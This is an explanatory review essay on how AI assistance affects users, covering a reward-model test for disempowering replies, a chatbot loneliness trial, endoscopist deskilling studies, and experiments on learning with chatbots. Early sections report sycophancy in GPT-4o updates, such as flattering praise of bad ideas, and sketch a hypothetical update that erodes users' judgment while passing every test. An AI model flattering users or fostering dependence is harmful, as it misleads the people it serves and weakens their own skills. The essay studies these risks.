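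The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reinforce the pattern. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, trained to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew, but their frequency didn't change much. So this reward model doesn't favour disempowering replies, as users apparently do, but it doesn't penalise them either.

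Deskilling mostly falls outside the study. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Their example of a harmless loss is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS is available. An analyst who can no longer write a query would probably not count as disempowered.

Outside researchers can rarely examine such data. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three other institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations, using the same privacy-preserving tool. Such arrangements could at least let someone other than the developer decide what to study.

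### Four weeks of daily use

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

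The random assignment most clearly affected how much time people spent. Those assigned the text version used it for 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one.

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less dependent, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but 0.06 points less dependent.

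The adjustment makes these figures harder to interpret than a plain comparison of randomised groups, because the voice affected how long people talked. Suppose a voice lowers loneliness by 0.04 when talking time is held constant, but also makes people talk for longer, which raises loneliness by 0.03. Giving someone the voice would then lower their loneliness by only 0.01. The adjusted figure leaves out the effect of the extra talking time, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the voice.

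The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot and more compulsive in using it. But the trial did not assign anyone to heavy use. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The chatbot may have made some people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more, and both could easily be true.

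The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. The trial had no group that stayed off chatbots, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Even so, the finding about heavy users is another reason not to assume that frequent use means users benefit. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but returning can also be a sign of dependence. OpenAI's own researchers described this pattern in the paper, dated 25 March 2025, a month before the company released a model whose test users were more likely to return daily.

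### What a milder fault would have looked like

The April update gives some support to people who trust trial and error, such as the reader who argued with Wentworth. OpenAI's reviews missed the fault, but the public found it within three days, and the company removed it, explained it and built a test for it. That was possible because the fault was obvious in single replies, such as the one praising the soggy cereal cafe, so nobody had to follow a user for a year to find it.

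Milder sycophancy remained after the outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly criticised "the last couple of" updates for the same fault. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. The sycophancy went back at least to November 2024, the date of the GPT-4o version that defended the person with the rubbish. People had been using such versions for months with far less protest than the April update met.

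OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August. The Times found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis or made it worse. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They could also have looked for signs of distress, but they did not.

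Those conversations at least contained evidence that a reader could have found. Suppose instead that an update gives sound advice and never flatters anyone, but is slightly more willing than the last version to settle users' quarrels for them. After a year, many users have become worse at seeing another person's side by themselves. The model would still give good answers on the fixed test sets. Expert testers would probably find it helpful and notice nothing wrong. In the A/B test, people would rate it highly and come back more often.

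After the launch, there would be no absurd replies to mock, and no version would look obviously worse than the one before. Users who began having more trouble with their friends would have little reason to connect the trouble with ChatGPT, and might well ask ChatGPT for advice about it.

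## Endoscopists after three months of AI assistance

In late 2021, four clinics in Poland joined a trial in which doctors used an AI tool for bowel examinations on some days but not on others. This let researchers see how doctors who regularly used the tool performed without it.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the body with a camera on a flexible tube, guides the tube to the far end of the large bowel and then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer.

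An endoscopist's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor overlooks, but if one doctor finds them in 20% of patients and a colleague finds them in 35% of similar patients, the first is probably missing many. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to get or die of colorectal cancer after the examination. The Hospitalist cites an estimate by Aziz and colleagues that each extra percentage point in the rate is associated with 3% less colorectal cancer.

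The adenoma detection rate is only a proxy for preventing cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. Software that points out tiny adenomas already on the screen could raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough, so a higher rate might prevent less cancer than it did before.

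### What trials of the tool measure

The software analyses the camera's picture as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may be an adenoma. Researchers usually evaluate the software by comparing detection rates with it on and off. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used the software and 36.7% when they didn't.

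Studies of routine practice have been less encouraging. Zhou's own hospital tried a tool for three months, saw no significant improvement and did not keep it. The strongest evidence that these tools work outside trials comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected VA facilities that received detection devices with 97 that did not.

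The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the devices seem to have added about 4.9 percentage points. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved about as much as those with low ones.

In a survey of 124 of the doctors, nearly 78% said they enjoyed using the technology, though a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Based on the detection rates and the survey, the VA decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

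That decision rested on good evidence about how doctors perform with the tool, but nobody measured how they perform without it. The researchers had no record of whether the tool was on during each examination, so they could not pick out the unaided ones. Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on doctors' skills as undetermined. According to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), an editorial published with the study warned that the tool might leave trainees with a weakness that stays hidden until the tool is taken away. Once every VA facility has the devices, it will also be harder to find VA doctors who have never used one.

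### Detection with the tool switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the Polish trial to measure what the VA study could not. The researchers collected records of diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly three months before and after each clinic got the AI tool. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after that, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

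| Period | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 examinations without the tool, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

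If Aziz and colleagues' estimate applied here, a fall of six points would be associated with about 20% more cancer. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as they had before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062). This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare and the confidence interval includes changes of up to about 0.03 in either direction, roughly half the starting figure.

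An ordinary evaluation could go wrong by using only the last two rows of the table. A researcher who had only those rows would conclude that the tool raised detection by about 3 points, though with so few patients the difference could easily be chance. Even with the tool, endoscopists found slightly fewer adenomas than in the first row, although that difference could also be chance. Kehoe made a similar mistake when he compared lead workers with colleagues who had also absorbed lead.

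Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may have come from doctors who had already used AI doing worse without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before. The VA result avoids this problem because Dominitz and colleagues compared each group of facilities with its own earlier results, and the comparison facilities had no AI devices.

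### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 of the study's examinations after the tool arrived, compared with 795 in a similar period before. Doctors who hurry may look less carefully, but the records don't include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether these doctors hurried.

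The patients also changed. The later unaided group had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would tend to lower detection, but a larger share of men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. However, Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. They also divided patients by age only into under 60 and 60 or over. Zhou thinks some unmeasured difference between the groups probably remains.

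The detection rate with the tool on is a reason to take these explanations seriously. If the new patients and heavier workload lowered detection by 6 percentage points whether the tool was on or off, and the tool added 3 points when it was on, doctors would have found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without it and 25.4% with it, almost exactly as they did. The results would be the same if patients and workload made no difference, but using the tool made doctors 6 points worse on their own and switching it on made up half of that loss.

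Separating these explanations would have required a comparison with similar Polish clinics that had no tool during the same months. If detection had fallen there too, the tool could not have been the cause.

The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic with the highest starting rate, and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the next highest. The other two clinics started at 22.9% and 21.7%, and fell by only 3.8 and 0.8 points. Budzyń and colleagues note that the large falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That may explain why some clinics fell further than others, but it doesn't easily explain the overall decline, because regression to the mean should also have raised the low rates, and neither rose.

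Much of the change came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate fell by 15.1 points. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, a drop that could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues don't offer a reason for the difference. If the tool affects doctors in general, a larger study should find a more even decline.

### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al.* (2026). The hospital put the tool in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. As in Poland, the researchers could observe doctors working without the tool while the hospital was also using it.

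The researchers matched 2,356 patients in rooms with the tool to 2,356 similar patients in rooms without it. They tracked detection with a running total. In its simplest form, the total rises when a doctor finds an adenoma, falls when they don't, and stays level if they keep to a target rate. Without the tool, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

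*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at one hospital, included no beginners, and was run partly by researchers who had helped develop the tool. It also describes the Polish decline as largest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because Budzyń and colleagues included only experienced ones.

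Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. If ordinary practice would have raised their detection rate by 5 points and the tool had lowered it by 4, the rate would still have risen by 1. The Japanese study had no group of doctors without access to the tool, so it can't rule this out. It does show that any harm was too small to outweigh the doctors' other gains, whereas in Poland detection fell by a fifth within months.

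The letter to *Endoscopy* draws a less comforting conclusion from the same Japanese data. Doctors in the rooms without the tool found larger adenomas, severely abnormal ones and invasive cancers significantly more often, and they found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of doctors in the rooms with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* suggests that the tool may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

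The letter argues that the difference is too consistent to be chance. But the Japanese study was not randomised, and patients with more worrying symptoms may have been placed in the rooms without the tool despite the matching. The VA study found no significant difference in cancer detection between facilities with and without devices, which also counts against a large effect. If the letter is right, though, a hospital's adenoma detection rate could rise while its doctors missed more cancers.

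A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens after doctors stop using the tool. It followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without the tool, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because the national register records this without a laboratory having to identify the growth first.

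| Doctors | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly differently from how it had at the start. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

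The experienced doctors are more like the Polish ones. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed runs from 0.76 to 1.12 times the starting odds. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less careful doctor misses first.

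There is also reason to be cautious about this group because the experienced doctors did no better with the tool than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and if so, they had no reason to get worse by using it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about a similar tool. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. The Polish doctors had also been practising for a long time, but their equipment switched the tool on automatically.

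### Lost skill or lower attention

Pedersen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why their result differs from the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors become less alert while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. That would explain the difference between Poland and Norway, but not the one between Poland and Japan, where the hospital also kept using the tool throughout and unaided detection did not decline.

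Lower attention is a more plausible explanation of the Polish decline than lost skill. The doctors had decades of experience and still did about half of their examinations without the tool. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on the tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while the tool was on. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically. Waiting for the marks could become a habit that persists without the tool, but Troya and colleagues did not test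 for this.

In another letter, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues don't consider this harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular work with the tool switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

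In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. If it is, the remedy depends on the cause, although the harm to patients whose adenomas are missed does not. Doctors who have lost a skill need practice, whereas doctors who have stopped looking carefully may need only a reminder or a few weeks without the tool.

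The cause also affects how anyone could detect the problem. If someone had tested the 19 Polish doctors on recorded colonoscopies, they might well have spotted as many polyps as ever, because people concentrate when they know they are being tested. Budzyń and colleagues found the decline in records of ordinary working days. The analyst at the insurance firm could likewise pass a test on faulty joins and still overlook one on a busy afternoon, because she expects the assistant to have got it right.

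## Practice with AI help and performance without it

Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who knew how to find adenomas long before they had an AI tool, learners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. A trainee analyst who has an AI assistant write her queries, for example, may do good work for a year without learning to write them herself. To study this risk, researchers let some people practise with AI and others without it, then give everyone an *unaided test*, which measures performance with the AI switched off.

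### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments of this kind with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with $3/5 + 1/4$ and ending with three-step sums. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The control group worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the same three problems without help.

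Everyone could skip a problem at any time. Pay didn't depend on the answers and there was no penalty for mistakes, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
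| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%), because people who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the chatbot's answers.

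This could account for nearly the whole gap. Suppose AI help had no effect, and 26% of the AI group would also have failed to qualify if they had worked alone. The 185 people left in that group would then include about 44 who would not have qualified alone. If those 44 solved 10% of the test problems and everyone else solved 74%, the group's average would be 59%, close to the 57% that Liu and colleagues found.

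In Experiment 2 they corrected for this by giving everyone three easy problems before the practice and excluding people who solved none of them, which made the exclusion rates 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with three worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping could easily be chance. The instructions may have added slightly to the gap, because they encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper.

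Experiment 3 replaced the fractions with questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question asked how the writer of one short text would respond to another. After five practice questions, the AI group did worse than the control group on three unaided questions and skipped more of them. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Adults don't lose their reading ability in fifteen minutes, so this result probably has more to do with effort than with skill.

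During practice, the AI group solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. A rater who read the chats would have seen instant, correct answers and had good reason to approve of them. Liu and colleagues don't report how participants rated the chatbot or whether they noticed any effect on themselves.

### People who asked for the answer

After Experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the unaided test, the people who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, almost the same as the control group.

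Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to ask for answers or hints, so their results don't establish that getting answers does the damage and getting hints does not. People who choose to copy an answer may already be less able or less willing to work one out. The groups had similar scores on the three problems at the start, but these were too easy to show who would persevere with harder ones.

People who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although both groups had practised alone. Chatbot use can't have caused this difference, so these people were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with. The 12-point gap is as large as the one between the control group and the people who asked for answers, which shows how much such initial differences can matter. Liu and colleagues therefore say that this part of their results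 is not necessarily causal.

### A term of school mathematics

A school experiment in Turkey comes closer to isolating the effect of hints, because the researchers chose which kind of chatbot each class got. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports on nearly 1,000 high school students who took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Together the sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

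In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on a set of problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor that used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions.

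The table shows the control group's average scores and what they would have been with each kind of AI, according to Bastani and colleagues' estimates.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged.

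Practicing with the plain chatbot did lower exam scores, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The main estimate is 5.4 points, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 to 10 points. The estimate from a simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had registered in advance, is 3.5 points.

A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have seen scores rise and the gap between strong and weak students narrow. But in the exam, the gap was about as wide as in the classes without AI.

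The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. These mistakes may not fully explain the students' lower exam scores, so a more accurate chatbot might not prevent the loss. Students did not do significantly worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to use faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. For problems that the chatbot always solved correctly, the analysis implies a loss of 3.5 points, about two thirds of the total loss, although this smaller loss could be due to chance.

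Bastani and colleagues think the students were mostly copying. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, though students who were following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Many people now use far more accurate models, but a correct answer is as easy to copy as a wrong one and gives the student less reason to check it.

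### What the students noticed

At the end of each exam, the students said how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse than the control group, but didn't think they had learned less or done worse. Those who had practised with the tutor rated their own performance higher than the control group rated its own, but the two groups' scores were about the same.

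Both AI groups also valued the help more than the control group did. They said they would give up two to four more minutes of an exam of about 30 minutes to have it.

The students gave these answers after taking an exam without the chatbot, so they had more hindsight than most people who press thumbs-up. That hindsight wasn't enough, because they couldn't see how they would have done if they had practised alone. A student who gets 27% in a hard exam can't tell that it might have been 32%, whereas the shopper in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop can learn that her television lacks 8K by looking at it.

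The ratings were still of some use. Students who practiced with the tutor rated their practice more useful than the other groups did, so a company that used these ratings to choose between the two chatbots would have picked the less harmful one. But it would also have wrongly concluded that the tutor taught more than a textbook. The tutor's higher ratings may partly reflect its accuracy, since it had the correct solutions and the plain chatbot was wrong half the time. Students might rate a plain chatbot that was always right above the tutor.

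### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job have less time set aside for practice than school students. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to both tasks. The researchers gave everyone up to 35 minutes, told them to work as fast as possible, and then quizzed them on Trio without AI.

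The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap is given as 17% in the paper, and the average scores are given as 50% and 67% in the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may have taught them to spot faults.

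The assistant didn't save much time either. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

To anyone judging the work, the assistant would still have looked useful. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The AI group found the tasks easier, and both groups said they enjoyed them. But the programmers without AI also reported learning more, so the programmers' self-reports, unlike those of the Turkish students, were at least right about which group had learned more. A company might therefore detect part of the effect by asking its users how much they learned, but not by asking whether they enjoyed the work. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this analysis, and with so few people it is only suggestive.

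The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Someone who reviewed only the finished code would have trouble telling these two groups apart. Seven people asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Four people who kept asking the assistant to check or repair their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, averaging 24%.

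These groups are tiny, and as in Liu and colleagues' study, people chose how to use the AI. Perhaps the two who asked follow-up questions would have understood Trio anyway.

### When AI help improves learning

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise algebra or statistics with hints written by ChatGPT or human tutors, or with no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given the tutors' hints.

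The comparison group partly explains why this result is more favourable than Bastani and colleagues'. Learners who get stuck with no help may learn very little, so almost any decent explanation helps them. The Turkish students without AI, by contrast, had their notes and a textbook, and Liu and colleagues showed the correct solution to anyone who got a practice problem wrong.

In a more surprising experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, some with access to ordinary AI tools. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain persisted a week later. Their essays written with AI were hardly better than the other students' essays, but those they wrote a week later without AI were better in style and relevance.

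These students mostly used AI to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% of those allowed to use it had it draft their answers. They also spent a smaller share of their time drafting. This may explain why their results differed from those at the Turkish school. Students practice mathematics by solving problems, so a chatbot that solves the problems for them takes away the practice. Drafting paragraphs may teach a student little about the topic, so AI that shortens the drafting leaves more time for learning. For students who had AI write for them, the improvement in quality disappeared when they had to write alone.

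People can learn from AI's work even without much practice of their own. In an experiment on writing cover letters, people worked longer and harder when they practised without AI. But those who only looked at an AI-written letter, without practising, improved as much as those who practised with an AI tool.

Longer-term evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Among most users, stronger signs went with slower growth in skill. This link did not appear among users who had qualified for one of two elite contests. Among some of those who reached the university contest, a larger shift in practice towards the pattern that suggests AI use went with better performance without AI.

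The paper's explanation is that the contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute. This explanation fits the results, but nobody assigned the users to practise with AI, and talented programmers may differ in many other ways. Codeforces also doesn't enforce any limit on AI, so results on the site don't reliably measure unaided performance.

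Students may not learn more from a more capable model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4, which reasons better. It suggests that the learning tasks seldom needed the newer model's extra ability. It also found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but this is weak evidence on whether effects build up, since a real difference can go undetected.

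### How much can hints do?

The Turkish tutor shows that a different design can avoid most of the harm from a plain chatbot built on the same model. Its instructions were to ask what the student had tried before offering help, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. Students sent it more messages and spent 13% more time with it. By the fourth session, they most often started a conversation with their own attempt at an answer.

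The experiment can't show which part of the tutor's design made the difference. The tutor withheld answers, but teachers had also given it the correct solution to every problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. To separate these effects, Bastani and colleagues would have needed another version that had the solutions but gave them out freely. They found that the plain chatbot's errors explain little of the loss in exam scores, which suggests that withholding the answer mattered more.

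Students who used the tutor scored much higher in practice, but on average they learned no more than students who used a textbook. The tutor's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of about 2. When a tutor supplies the next step each time a student gets stuck, the practice score measures the student and the tutor together, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether the tutor's hints were teaching anything.

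*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also supports limiting what the AI tells students. It describes mentoring for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not give answers, and argues that this design can help students manage their own learning.

But in the school experiment, the laptops opened only the assigned chatbot, and staff watched to make sure that students didn't use anything else. Few products have that advantage, because a student at home who gets a hint but wants the answer can open another chatbot in seconds. Liu and colleagues think such tools would help only a little, because AI makes it so tempting to hand over the work. They argue that developers should change what they optimise their systems for.

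### Missed practice, frustration or lasting loss

In all three sets of experiments, the people who did worse may not have lost any skill they had before. Liu and colleagues' control group had just worked through a dozen sums, including one that appeared again on the test. The people who had asked for answers had missed that practice. Their scores fell by 11 points between the easy problems at the start and the harder ones at the end, while the control group's rose by 1. The more likely explanation is that practice prepared the control group for the harder problems, not that the others forgot how to add fractions. Missing practice every day would still matter.

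Frustration could also explain part of Liu and colleagues' results. People who have had instant answers for ten minutes may find the next problem annoying and skip it, particularly if their pay is the same either way. The control group in Experiment 2 lost its sidebar too, but three worked examples are much less to lose than an AI that answers every question. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The test came straight after the practice, so the experiments don't show whether this feeling wears off by the next day or returns with each use and leads people to hand more work to AI.

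This explanation fits the other studies less well. The Turkish students' exams counted towards their grades, and after the first session they knew that they wouldn't have the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap on questions about faults in code, which the control group had practised dealing with most. Frustration, by contrast, would probably have lowered all the scores.

None of the three studies followed people for long after the AI help ended. The Turkish experiment lasted a term, but each exam covered only that day's topic, so it didn't test what students remembered at the end of the year. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a more lasting loss of knowledge. The gains in the essay experiment lasted a week, so longer follow-up could find either harm or benefit.

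It is also hard to keep participants from using AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did so in the next trial despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment sites and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use. Anyone who ignored the request could have scored well on the "unaided" test, which could have made the gap between the groups look larger or smaller than it was.

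Companies have far more data than any of these researchers. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use cover work on a huge scale but don't measure whether anyone is learning, and that experiments measure learning only in small groups.

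## Radiotherapy planning and the skills that checking needs

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI tool, much longer than the experiments on learners lasted. The specialists had to check the tool's work, and some came to feel that they were getting worse at it.

The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan to hide its real name, helps plan radiation treatment. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to control the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and nobody can undo a dose once the patient has received it. In a typical team, a radiation oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist works out the plan. RadPlan drafts the plan, which the team then reviews and adjusts.

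The hospital used RadPlan at five sites in North America. Over 12 months, 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators took part in the study. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

### From fewer alternatives to slower planning

By the usual measures, RadPlan was a success. Planning became 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff felt more confident.

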